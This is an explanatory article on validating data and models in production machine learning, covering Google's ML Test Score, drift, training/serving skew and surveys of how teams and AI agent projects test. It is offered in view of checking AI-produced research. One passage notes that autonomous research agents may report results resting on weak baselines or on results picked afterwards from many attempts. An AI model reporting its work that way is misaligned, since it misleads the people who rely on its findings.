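# Data and model validation suites from production machine learning, and their use for checking AI-produced research

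## What production teams check, and how a research experiment differs

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them by hand. The result is a model, a large set of numbers used to turn an input into a prediction. Many companies run models as continuing services, for example to rank search results or filter spam, which engineers call running a model in production.

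Ordinary software often crashes when it has a serious fault, but a model that receives the wrong inputs usually keeps returning predictions, most of which look plausible. A fault that lets a program finish normally but makes its result wrong is called a silent error. Zinkevich warns in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, that machine learning systems suffer from silent errors more than other kinds of system do. Companies have responded with suites of automatic tests for their data, training code and finished models. AI systems now also run experiments and write them up, which raises the question of whether the same tests could check research. However, the tests were developed in a very different setting, which a small example can illustrate.

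### From a click to a prediction and back

A search site that earns money when someone clicks an ad needs to estimate how likely a click is to choose which ad to show. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the model Google uses for this, which has billions of weights and handles well over 100,000 requests a second. In the paper's example, the model might give one shop's ad a 15.3% chance of a click for the query "yarn for sale" and another's 10.4%. An auction uses these estimates to set what advertisers pay, so their size matters as well as their order.

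The work begins with a log, where the site writes a row each time it shows an ad. The row records the query, the ad, the device, the time, and whether the user clicked. Whether the user clicked is the label, the answer that the model should learn to predict, and a row with its label makes one training example. Rows can go missing without any error message. Zinkevich describes how engineers at Google Plus, a former social network, copied a data pipeline from one page to use for another. The original page ranked fresh posts, so its pipeline dropped old ones on purpose. The new page needed the old posts, but the copied pipeline still dropped them.

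Next, code turns each row into features. A feature is a measurable property of the thing to predict, such as a word in the query or the number of clicks an ad received last week. Many features come from tables that another team maintains, and a table can stop updating while the systems that use it keep running. Google's app store once used a table that was six months out of date; according to Zinkevich, refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%. He also describes cases where a feature present in 90% of examples suddenly drops to 60% because somebody changed the code that fills it in.

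Training then adjusts the model's numbers until its predictions fit the logged clicks. Clicks are rare, so Anil and colleagues keep only a sample of the unclicked examples and give each one extra weight to make up for those they drop. Suppose the small site keeps one unclicked row in ten, and a programmer forgets the weights. If the true click rate is 2%, then of every 100 rows the training code receives 2 clicks and about 10 non-clicks. The model learns a click rate near 17%, and the site would overvalue every ad. The code still runs without crashing, and a common measure of quality, the area under the ROC curve, may not reveal the mistake either. This measure is the chance that the model scores a clicked example above an unclicked one, so it depends only on the order of the predictions, which in the ideal case the mistake doesn't change.

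Before the new model goes live, the team tests it on examples it has not trained on. The team usually divides the data into training data to fit the model, validation data to help choose settings such as the model's size, and test data for the final measurement. Click data should be split by date. Zinkevich's rule is that a model built on data up to January 5th should be tested on data from January 6th onward. If a team instead shuffles the whole month and tests on a random tenth, the score looks valid but does not measure how the model will perform in service, where it cannot learn from clicks made the same afternoon as those it predicts. Google's click predictor avoids this problem by going through the examples in time order and predicting each one before training on it.

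Even a correct split leaves some faults hidden. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues), Google's 2017 checklist for production systems, gives the hypothetical example of a model whose overall accuracy rises by 1% while its accuracy in one country falls by 50%. It also notes that a bug in a feature becomes almost impossible to detect once it affects both the training and test data, because the model is tested on the same wrong values it learned from and the score looks fine.

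Research courses rarely mention training/serving skew, a difference between the inputs a model trains on and those it receives in use. (Zinkevich uses the term more broadly, for any gap in performance between training and service.) It can arise because the live site must compute each feature within a fraction of a second, while the training program computes it from stored logs, often with separate code. Suppose a team adds a feature for the number of ads a user has clicked in the past hour. Older rows lack it, so someone writes code to fill it in from the logs, and that code accidentally counts the click the model is supposed to predict. The feature looks highly predictive in training, but the advantage disappears in service because the click has not happened yet. Breck and colleagues recommend saving a sample of the features the live system actually used, with an identifier on each example,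 and checking that they exactly match the training versions.

The cycle then repeats, because users, queries and ads all change. Google's predictor trains continuously as new examples arrive, and other systems retrain at intervals. Retraining can also make a model worse. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018), which concerns ads in search results, notes that a model trained from scratch on data that include Labor Day, an American holiday, may learn from a mix of inputs unlike any other day's. The retraining job still finishes normally, so the site gets a slightly worse model the next day without any error to signal the problem.

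### Names for what changes

Many of these checks begin with a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields a dataset has and what values they may take. *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2018) gives a small schema that requires every row to have a field named "event" with exactly one value, either CLICK or CONVERSION (usually a purchase or sign-up). A row with the value IMPRESSIONS triggers an alert, and someone then has to decide whether the row is wrong or the schema is out of date.

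Drift is change in the data over time, measured against an earlier batch. If 40% of last week's rows came from phones and 55% of this week's did, the data have drifted, whether or not anyone made a mistake.

Dataset shift is the wider term, for any difference between the distributions of two datasets, such as training data and test data. *Shift Happens* (2021) writes it as P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y), where X stands for the features and Y for the label. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* separates three forms according to which part of that joint distribution moves:

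- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the relation of label to input, P(Y | X), stays the same. A classifier of cats and dogs trains on photographs and then meets only cartoons.
- Label shift: the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes, but examples with a given label look as they did before. A disease becomes more common while its symptoms remain what they were.
- Concept shift: the relation P(Y | X) itself changes. The same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States, so a correct answer in one region is wrong in another.

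Data checks that look only at a model's inputs cannot detect concept shift if the inputs stay the same. The chapter gives an extreme example in which the pictures don't change but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A test that compares only the pictures would find no difference. Detecting the shift requires new labels, which some tasks provide much sooner than others. In click prediction, the label arrives moments after the prediction, but for a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a ten-year loan, it can take years.

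### Why every check needs a reference

A test of ordinary software pairs an input with its correct output. For example, a sorting program given the list 3, 1, 2 should return 1, 2, 3. Software engineers call whatever determines if the output is correct a test oracle. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, explain that a learned model generally lacks one because nobody can write down its proper output in advance. If a model predicts a 15.3% chance that a user will click a yarn ad, whether that user clicks neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. A poor average score doesn't show where the fault is either. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, note that low accuracy typically results from the combined effect of the training data, the team's own program and the underlying software library, any of which may contain the fault.

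*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts the available oracles into broad groups. Some come from a formal specification, and others from related material such as a previous version of the program. An implicit oracle covers faults that are obvious in any program, such as a crash. When none of these is available, a person judges the output. The implicit oracle misses silent errors by definition, so an automatic check for them has to compare the result with something else that people have reason to trust, which is the check's reference. Six kinds of reference recur in machine learning.

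| Reference | A comparison it allows | How the reference can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written expectation | The "event" field against a schema's list of allowed values | The writer forgot a legitimate value, or set limits so wide that faults fit inside them |
| Earlier data | Today's share of empty fields against last week's | Last week's data already had the fault |
| Another code path | A feature's value in service against its value in training | Both paths call the same faulty function |
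| Independent implementation | The outputs of two programs written from one description | Both programmers made the same mistake |
| Repeated run | A model's score against the score from training it again | Chance alone moves the score, and a fault in the code recurs every time |
| Published number | A measured accuracy against the figure in a paper | The paper used a different set-up, or its figure is wrong |

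A written expectation can state a relation instead of a value, for example that an extra space in a query should leave the predicted click rate unchanged. Checking such a relation is called metamorphic testing. The tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the output is known, then compares the two outputs. This method needs no oracle, although Marijan and Gotlieb add that writing such relations is laborious for a system with a large range of inputs. They are also cautious about independent implementations, which require extra runs and can share errors, so agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than it looks.

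Anil and colleagues report that training a model twice with the same architecture, settings and data may give very different measurements. A quantity's noise floor is the amount it varies between such runs, and a check that ignores it will flag chance variation as a fault.

A false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong, and a missed fault is the opposite mistake. Barr and colleagues formalize the distinction. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle misses faults. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. In general no oracle is both, so a team has to choose which mistake it would rather make.

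On large datasets, a statistical test can set off an alert over a change too small to matter. Suppose the search site logs a million rows a day, and the share from phones moves from 50.0% to 50.2%. A chi-squared test, a standard way to compare such shares, puts the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance at about 1 in 200, which would trigger an alert at a typical threshold. With a thousand rows a day, the test would miss the same change. In both cases the change is probably real but harmless. Breck and colleagues gave this as one reason for avoiding the chi-squared test in Google's data validator, because it produces many false alarms on large data, where a little drift is normal. False alarms also increase with the number of checks. A pipeline with 1,000 features and a 1% false alarm rate per feature would send its engineers ten false alerts a day, and they would stop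 reading them. Looser thresholds would reduce the false alarms, but they would also miss more faults.

### The one-off experiment

A one-off experiment is a study run once to support a claim, not as part of a continuing service. For example, a researcher who suspects that click models should give more weight to recent days might download a public dataset of ad clicks and train a baseline, the existing method she will compare with her own. She then trains her version, and the area under the curve rises from 0.792 to 0.797. The study ends when she puts the two figures in a table.

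The researcher lacks much of what protects the search site. There is no batch from yesterday for a drift check to compare against, no live system that computes the features a second time, no users whose fresh clicks could contradict the model, and no on-call engineer to receive an alert. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the researcher has only offline testing, on historical data, whereas a company can add online testing after launch, for instance by giving some customers the old model and others the new one. A company may still notice a missed fault in its revenue a few days later, but if the researcher's baseline read a truncated data file, the gap of 0.005 goes into the paper and stays there.

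Researchers also have less reason than production teams to look for some silent errors. A silent error in production tends to cost money, so somebody has a motive to find it. But when a research error weakens the baseline or leaks test answers into training, it makes the new method look better, which is what the researcher was hoping for.

Breck and colleagues wrote their checklist for production systems, and its lowest score, zero, is described as "More of a research project than a productionized system." But the researcher has some advantages over the search site. Her dataset doesn't change, so she can specify exactly what it should contain. If she has enough computing power, she can train the baseline five times to find out whether 0.005 exceeds the noise floor. She may also find a published figure for the same baseline on the same data. And she can tolerate a higher rate of false alarms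 than an engineer who faces them every morning, because she only has to go through the list once.

A research agent is an AI system that runs experiments and writes up the results with little human direction, in some cases from the first idea to a finished manuscript. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous Research Agents* that such a manuscript may rest on a weak baseline, an unreproducible run or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. Of the 24 systems they examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. When no person has watched the experiment, automatic checks have to replace some of the small doubts a researcher might have had along the way.

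## The ML Test Score: 28 tests and how they are scored

Google's ML Test Score consists of 28 tests and a rule for combining their results into one number. Breck and colleagues drew the tests from years of running production systems, including the ad click predictor. Teams tend to put off reducing technical debt, the extra work that today's shortcuts will cause later, because it is hard to measure. Breck and colleagues hoped a score would help teams reduce it. The idea for the score came from Test Certified, an earlier Google programme that ranked teams on how well they tested ordinary software and had led many of them to improve.

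### The 28 tests

Each test is a statement that should be true of the system. Engineers check it as often as they can and fix the system if it is false. The tests fall into four groups of seven.

| | Data | Model | Infrastructure | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A schema records what each feature should look like | Colleagues review every model specification, and a repository stores it | Training twice gives the same model | The team hears about changes in the systems it depends on |
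| 2 | Every feature improves the predictions | Offline measures track live results | The code that specifies the model has unit tests | Inputs match the schema in training and in service |
| 3 | No feature costs more than it is worth | The team has tuned all settings | A test runs the whole pipeline | Features have the same values in training and in service |
| 4 | Features obey project rules, such as a ban on using age | The team knows how much quality an old model loses | A quality check comes before release | The live model is not too old |
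| 5 | The pipeline protects private data | A simpler model does no better | Engineers can follow one example through the model step by step | No invalid numbers appear in the model |
| 6 | The team can add features quickly | Quality is good enough on every important subset of the data | A new model first serves a small share of users (a "canary") | Speed and memory use have not worsened |
| 7 | The code that computes features has tests | The model works for different groups of people | The team can quickly go back to an older model | Predictions on live data have not worsened |

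Some of the 28 tests are more like management goals. For example, Breck and colleagues say that a very efficient team can take a new feature from idea to production in one to two months. Most of the others describe a check that a program can run.

For the schema test, a team might record that an adult's height should be between one and ten feet, one of the paper's examples. The quickest way to make a schema is to compute statistics from the training data and adjust them, but the schema may then include faults already in the data. Breck and colleagues suggest that a team might instead write down its expectations before looking at the data, to avoid being biased by it.

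The simpler-model test compares the production model with a very basic one, such as a linear model, which adds up a few weighted features. If a large neural network can't beat the basic model, either the pipeline has a fault or the added complexity isn't justified. A model that passes at launch may fail later. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) reports that the travel site Booking.com ran experiments on live users to compare simple baselines with production systems that it wasn't retraining on a schedule. In most cases the baseline was not meaningfully worse, although the systems had beaten baselines in earlier tests.

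The reproducibility test checks whether training twice on the same data produces identical models. Suppose an engineer rewrites some feature code to make it faster. If training is reproducible, she can train on the output of the old and new code and check that the two models match exactly. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from her change or from chance. Deep learning often fails this test. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, removes one cause, but threads running in parallel can still deliver the training data in a different order each time.

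Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, should run quickly, but training a model is slow. Breck and colleagues therefore recommend testing model code by generating random input data and training for a single step of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error. They found that this catches many common mistakes in using machine learning libraries. Because the one-step test will mostly catch mistakes that raise an error, they also suggest checking that the model's error falls over a few training steps, or that the model can memorize a small dataset. They advise against comparing a partly trained model with a saved copy from an earlier run. Such a test often fails for harmless reasons, the cause is hard to identify, and engineers may be tempted to replace the saved copy without investigating.

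The test for training/serving skew uses the logged live features described in the previous section. Breck and colleagues recommend tracking how many features differ between training and serving, and how many examples are affected for each one. A team that cannot match individual examples can compare summaries, such as a feature's average and its share of missing values, but it then has to choose thresholds and will miss any error that leaves the summaries unchanged.

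One way to run the last monitoring test is to compare predicted probabilities with what users do. Of the cases where a model predicts a 90% chance of a click, about 90% should end in one. This check would quickly expose the forgotten weights in the earlier example, because the model would predict far more clicks than users made. However, passing it proves little, because a useless model that gave every ad the average click rate would pass too.

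### From tests to a score

A team earns half a point for a test that it runs by hand, if it documents and shares the results. It earns a full point if a system runs the test automatically on a regular basis. The points in each group add up to at most 7, and the final score is the lowest of the four sums:

score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

Suppose the search site's team has 3.0 points for data, 2.5 for the model, 1.5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. Its score is the lowest of the four, 0.5, whereas the mean would be about 1.9. Adding three automatic data tests would leave the score at 0.5, but adding one new automatic monitoring test would raise it to 1.5. A team that automated all 21 tests in three groups and did nothing in the fourth would score zero.

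Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they consider all four groups important and wanted a team to have to work on every one of them to raise its score. They acknowledge the drawback that an engineer's work often doesn't change the result. Somebody who spends a month on data tests while monitoring is the weakest group will see no increase. The minimum also conflicts with their reason for giving every test the same number of points. They wanted a team to be able to raise its score by working on any test, but with the minimum this only works for tests in the weakest group.

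| Final score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | A research project more than a production system |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but reliability may have serious gaps |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first round of preparation for production, which may need more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonable testing, some of which the team could still automate |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automatic testing and monitoring, suitable for critical systems |
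| Above 5 | Exceptional testing and monitoring |

Breck and colleagues calibrated these bands on several Google systems and report that the scores broadly matched people's general impressions of those systems. This is weak support, because the impressions came from inside the same company and the paper doesn't compare the scores with any count of failures. The bands had already changed slightly from the first version, *What's your ML Test Score?*, which Sculley (2016) presented at a workshop on reliable machine learning. That version gave one point for a manual test and two for an automatic one, and a score of 11 fell in a gap between its top two bands.

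### What 36 Google teams had in place

The authors also went through the list with 36 teams from across Google. No test was in place at more than 80% of the teams, but for most tests, at least half the teams earned some credit. The teams described their own systems, so the true figures may be lower.

Just asking the questions revealed some problems. One team had a thousand-line file that computed its input features, with no tests. Another ran a worldwide service and realized during the interview that it had no way to notice poor predictions in a single country. A team working on speech was confident that its system couldn't be biased, because "we just get vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked how well the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had more to look into.

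Several teams relied on engineers elsewhere to catch errors, either in the features they took from a larger service or in the predictions they passed to a larger system. Breck and colleagues accept that this offers some protection, but the larger team may need different things from the data, and a small system's errors can go unnoticed among the noise of a big one. Castelli and colleagues describe such a gap at Booking.com, where the team that used a model for recommending departure airports shared responsibility for it with the team that had developed it and the team that maintained its data. When a data source failed, the model started to recommend only the most popular airport in the dataset. A later review found that weaknesses in ownership, monitoring and testing had let the fault last longer than it should have.

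Teams were much more likely to run a test when their tools made it easy. Many used a canary because their release system already supported one. A team without that support had tried it once and found it so painful that it vowed not to repeat it. Far fewer had an integration test, which runs the whole pipeline from raw data to live prediction. Those that had one often left out training, partly because training tended to be a loose collection of scripts and manual steps.

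Breck and colleagues call the skew test "perhaps the most important and least implemented" of all the tests. Skew had caused production problems for many teams, but the test is difficult to build. They propose building it into shared software so that many teams can use it. They estimated that a hypothetical system built on TFX, Google's platform for training pipelines, would already count as reasonably tested if its team followed the standard recommendations. They had not yet scored any real system built that way.

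The list also fit some of the interviewed teams badly. Teams that worked only with images or audio felt that many of the data tests didn't apply to them. Breck and colleagues reply that looking through raw images is still worthwhile because it can reveal, for example, a background that appears suspiciously often with the right answer. Other teams had few labels or none, which makes it hard to measure a model's quality before release or how quickly it goes stale. One such team wrote simple rules to label its data and trained a model on those labels. Human raters preferred the model to the rules, but none of the 28 tests covers the rules.

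### Later versions

Other organizations have used the list to guide reviews and teaching. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) sets out a staged review process and recommends a similar scorecard for the stage when a team connects a model to existing production systems. *ML Testing*, a grading guide from the Dutch university TU Delft, requires at least one test from each of the list's four groups for a grade of "Good".

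*Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of a system's quality the tests address. Two practitioners at Booking.com rated how strongly each test contributes to 29 attributes, such as accuracy and readability. By their ratings, the full list covers 17 of the 29 and is weakest on ownership, readability and how easily people can find the system. The researchers then combined several lists and searched for a small set of practices that would cover nearly all the attributes. Five of the 24 they selected come from the ML Test Score, but the skew test isn't among them. Its omission doesn't contradict Breck and colleagues, because the search favored practices that contribute to many attributes, and a test that prevents one common and serious failure can contribute to few.

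Booking.com later built its own score, which Castelli and colleagues describe. It gives a system 0 for each attribute with no gap, 1 for a small gap and 2 for a large one, then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

Q = 100 × (1 − sum of gaps / (2 × number of attributes))

This score is an average, so strong attributes can make up for weak ones. To limit that, the company also assigns each system a maturity level from 1 to 5, with required attributes for each level. A system can therefore improve its score considerably and still stay at a low level. Every month, a program reads a central register of models and rates nearly everything automatically, and people judge only whether the code is readable and modular. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (2025) describes a narrower automated score based on four measures: recent offline evaluation, trial runs on live traffic,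 unit tests and performance monitoring.

Applications built on language models need different measures. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, points out that the ML Test Score focuses on traditional machine learning, and proposes a release check that covers five results, including safety, response time and how often answers cite evidence. A new version is released only if all five pass. As with the minimum in the ML Test Score, a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. In 38 runs on a single marketing assistant, the check rejected two versions outright, both of which would have passed without the measure for citing evidence.

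*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) uses a weighted average instead, but a version that violates policy fails regardless of its average. When a measure is missing, the formula leaves it out and divides by the sum of the remaining weights. In the experiments, one measure of answer quality came back empty on every run, so it had no effect on any score. The tool lists missing measures beside the score. The ML Test Score is stricter because a test that nobody runs earns no points.

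Language models can also do the grading. *Checklists and LLM prompts for efficient and effective test creation*, by Shiu, Au Yeung and colleagues, describes a tool that reads a project's tests and scores them against a separate checklist, using 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-3.5 tended to score good tests too low. On one project, GPT-4o marked all seven items as satisfied, although human graders had found one missing and another only partly met. Both models are old, and newer ones may well grade more accurately.

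### Does a higher score mean fewer failures?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether systems with higher ML Test Scores fail less often. Zhang and colleagues classify the score as a measure of test adequacy, or how well a team has tested its system.

The closest evidence comes from later scores developed by companies. Castelli and colleagues report that old systems with low scores at Booking.com had a steadily worsening effect on the business, while systems with high scores kept their value. They give no figures, and the comparison is partly circular because Booking.com's score includes success in experiments on users. They also found higher scores in teams with several machine learning practitioners. Such teams might have fewer failures even without the tests, so a fair study would need to compare teams of similar size and experience and count incidents that occur after scoring.

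Uber's *Model Excellence Scores* (2024) reports that the overall prediction performance of Uber's models improved by 60% after the company introduced an earlier scoring system. There was no comparison group, and some of the gain may come from a tool Uber built in response to the scores to retune every model regularly. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) does report fewer production failures, but for a different method, in which developers derive tests from the needs of the surrounding system.

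*ProdPilot* (2026) comes closer to checking practices against outcomes. It describes a tool that prepares AI-written software for release, and it uses data from 684 real deployments to estimate which practices predict whether a project deploys. But a model with a silent error can still deploy, so successful deployment is weak evidence that a project has avoided the faults the ML Test Score is meant to prevent.

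## Which tests teams actually run

The 36 teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed all worked at Google. Other researchers have since surveyed and interviewed engineers elsewhere, or read the tests in published code. These studies can seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. A project's code may contain a test that nobody runs, a system may run a test every night without anyone reading the result, or a team may see a failed test and still release the model.

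### Surveys and interviews up to 2023

*Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2020) ranks 29 practices by adoption, based on a survey of 313 members of machine learning teams. Respondents rated how fully their team followed each practice on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".

| Practice | Rank out of 29 |
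|---|---|
| Measure the training objective with a clear metric | 1 |
| Keep versions of data, models, settings and scripts | 3 |
| Measure model quality continuously during development | 4 |
| Build and test the software after every change (continuous integration) | 16 |
| Check for skew between models | 17 |
| Check that input data is complete and balanced | 18 |
| Check data from outside sources for obvious faults | 22 |
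| Test the code that computes features | 23 |
| Run automated regression tests, which check that old functions still work | 27 |

Most teams had a metric, but far fewer tested the data and code that produced it. Only 9.6% said they fully checked outside data, though about two-thirds did so at least partly. Research organizations reported lower adoption overall, but the gap mostly disappeared when Serban and colleagues excluded deployment practices.

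The survey spread through the researchers' contacts, social media and meetup groups, so it probably reached teams with an unusual interest in good engineering. Serban and colleagues found that respondents' answers on six practices, including regression tests and code review, predicted how highly they rated their own team's software. But the same person gave both sets of answers, so optimistic respondents could produce this link even if the tests had no effect.

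Missing data checks matter partly because bad data often causes trouble. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West African countries, working in high-stakes fields such as health and conservation. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data compounds and causes harm later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project. The figures depend on what people remembered and on what the researchers counted as a cascade. They may also be higher than in fields such as advertising, where clean data is easier to collect.

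In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in production, for 45 to 75 minutes each. Nine described continuous checks on live features or predictions, such as limits on a column's values. Four engineers mentioned accidentally flipped labels and three mentioned forgotten random seeds, but most other faults were specific to one system, which makes it hard to write tests for them in advance.

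One engineer described a large code change that had flipped the training labels. A colleague noticed the error while reading the code. The engineer couldn't think of any other way the team would have found it, because it would have lowered accuracy only slightly in production. But a different engineer in the same study said code review wasn't worth the effort.

Shankar and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and open calls in online communities. According to a later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), the main themes had emerged by the 16th interview. That suggests the list of problems is fairly complete for this kind of engineer, but 18 volunteers can't show how common each problem is.

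*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) classified the tests in 11 open-source projects by hand, which avoids relying on what teams say they test. The tests covered 17 properties, but projects tested only 20–30% of these often, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. Tests of fairness were most common in recommendation systems, at 6%, and tests of security and privacy in computer vision, at 2%. Practice varied a lot between projects, so a sample of 11 gives only a rough picture. Companies also keep most of their test code private, and it could be better or worse than what they publish.

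### Tests of language model agents

Since 2025, several studies have looked at software built around language models, especially agents, in which the model chooses actions such as running code or searching the web. The largest by number of tests is *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, by Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025). They collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications that use them, then classified a sample of 759 by hand.

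More than 70% of the tests concerned the tools that an agent calls and the workflows that connect its steps. Less than 5% concerned the model's planning, and about 1% concerned prompts, the written instructions to the model. The focus on tools makes some sense, because a tool should return the same output every time and a model often doesn't. But these tests can miss changes in the model's behavior, which Hasan and colleagues illustrate with an invented home assistant. When a user says it is too dark to read, the assistant turns on the lights. After the provider updates the model, the assistant starts asking whether the user would like a lamp on. The ordinary tests still pass because every tool still works.

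Ten applications contained about 70% of the application tests, and Hasan and colleagues sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests. The percentages for applications therefore mostly describe a few large projects.

Estimates of how many agent projects have tests differ widely. Hasan and colleagues found at least two test files in only 439 (38%) of 1,144 active applications. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found conventional tests in 87.3% of 157 agent projects. Much of the difference probably arises because Dai and colleagues included only projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, while Hasan and colleagues set no such minimum for applications. Hasan and colleagues also counted only Python files whose names began with "test_". Even among Dai and colleagues' more popular projects, only 49.7% had anything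 that evaluated the agent's behaviour, such as benchmark tasks or adversarial prompts.

Tests don't necessarily catch faults. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) used mutation testing to measure how well the tests of ten popular agents do so. In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to the code, such as reversing a comparison, and reruns the tests. The mutation score is the share of these changes that make at least one test fail. The researchers focused on code that depends on the language model's output, such as code that reads the model's answer and decides which tool to call.

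On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 33.6% of the faults. The number of tests did not reliably predict the share of faults caught. Aider, a coding assistant, and PR-Agent, a code reviewer, each have about 20,000 lines of code and just under 500 tests, but Aider's tests caught 35% of the faults and PR-Agent's caught 17%. The two agents built for research scored lowest. Tests caught 4.5% of the faults in GPT Researcher, which gathers information and writes reports, and 3.6% in RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research and development.

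Artificial faults are only a stand-in for real ones, but the existing tests had missed real bugs too. Xiong and colleagues built a tool to write further tests for this code, and it found 122 bugs in the ten agents. Developers had confirmed 69 of them by publication. Agents in general are probably less well tested than these ten, since each needed at least 10,000 stars and a working test suite to be included.

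Public code also contains little information about how companies judge the agents they deploy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 case studies and a survey with 306 responses, 86 of which concerned agents in production or on trial. Among the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% had people check the output, 52% used another language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no set of test tasks with expected answers. Only 39% of surveyed teams compared their agent with existing software or human work. The researchers recruited participants mainly through their own networks and events linked to Berkeley. With only 31 answers on evaluation methods, the ranking of language-model judges above fixed rules could easily be due to chance.

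### Automatic runs and changed decisions

There is much less evidence on whether tests run automatically. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) reports average test automation of 77.3% in 300 open-source deep learning projects. That figure is based on finding testing tools in the source code, which shows that developers could run tests easily, but not that a system ran them after each change. In the survey by Serban and colleagues, continuous integration ranked 16th of 29 practices. Logs from the systems that run the tests would be better evidence, because they would show how often each test ran and what happened after a failure.

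Interviews show that some automatic checks have almost no effect on what people do. One engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that a data monitoring service was mainly useful for explaining a drop in performance afterwards, not for preventing one. Evaluation before release had more influence. Many of the interviewees' companies release a model in stages, often starting with a canary, and stop if it does badly. An engineer at a large advertising company estimated that only 40–50% of ideas reached a first launch and that the company later dropped about half of those. Legal and privacy objections accounted for some of these losses, so the figures don't measure the effect of testing alone.

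Checks on agents can also lead directly to an action. In the case studies by Pan and colleagues, every team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers. At two companies, the judge gave each answer a confidence score. Experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the others, in case the judge was too confident.

Tests seem to have little effect on whether projects accept code written by agents. In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from several coding agents. The share that included tests rose from 31% to 52% over time, but projects accepted pull requests with and without tests at similar rates. The similar rates are hard to interpret because the pull requests with tests were also larger, and Haque and colleagues didn't assess the tests'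 quality.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs in which agents tried to fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. Under the standard instructions, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files on 97.6% of the 500 tasks and solved 63.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% and solved 71.8%. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of tasks solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. The new instructions substantially changed the cost of the runs for three of the models.

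This may be partly because the files had more statements that print a value than assertions, which state what the value should be and fail if it is different. A printed value leaves the agent to judge whether it looks right. The result doesn't show that testing is useless, because agents followed the changed instructions on only 37–93% of tasks, depending on the model, and could still run a project's existing tests. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may write better tests.

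### Why teams drop checks

False alarms were the most common complaint in the interviews by Shankar and colleagues. Teams often put an alert on every input and output column, so something crossed a limit on most days. One engineer ignored most alerts and estimated 90% needed no immediate action. Another said new colleagues panicked on their first shift, so a second person joined each shift to learn from the first. That company was building a model to filter its alerts. Engineers at Meta also silenced alerts from data checks, as the next section describes.

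Better alert thresholds would help, but one engineer said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values". The labels that would show whether an alert mattered can arrive weeks late. Some teams avoid the problem by retraining every day, so they worried little about gradual drift. Daily retraining does not help with a corrupted column, because the new model learns from the corrupted data.

Checks also need upkeep. Engineers set limits by hand, and after they left, their teams no longer knew the reasons for those limits. In one language system, the common words changed over time, so the team had to keep updating the code that prepared the text. At another company, each engineer had a slightly different copy of the evaluation notebook, so two people could disagree about whether the same model had passed.

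It is often unclear who should do this work. Giving each feature an owner and recording why it exists ranked last among the 29 practices in the survey by Serban and colleagues. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* notes that data work can involve collectors, annotators, developers, database teams and legal teams. A fault can start with one group and first become visible to another.

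Teams at Google tended to run the tests that their tools made easy, and agent developers may do the same. DeepEval, which uses a language model to grade an agent's answers, appeared in about 1% of the tests that Hasan and colleagues classified. They suggest that many developers don't know about such tools and that frameworks should support them better. Poor awareness and support can't be the whole explanation, because some teams have nothing to test against. Two companies in the case studies by Pan and colleagues spent months collecting and labelling examples. Another customized its agent so heavily for each client that a shared set of test tasks was impractical.

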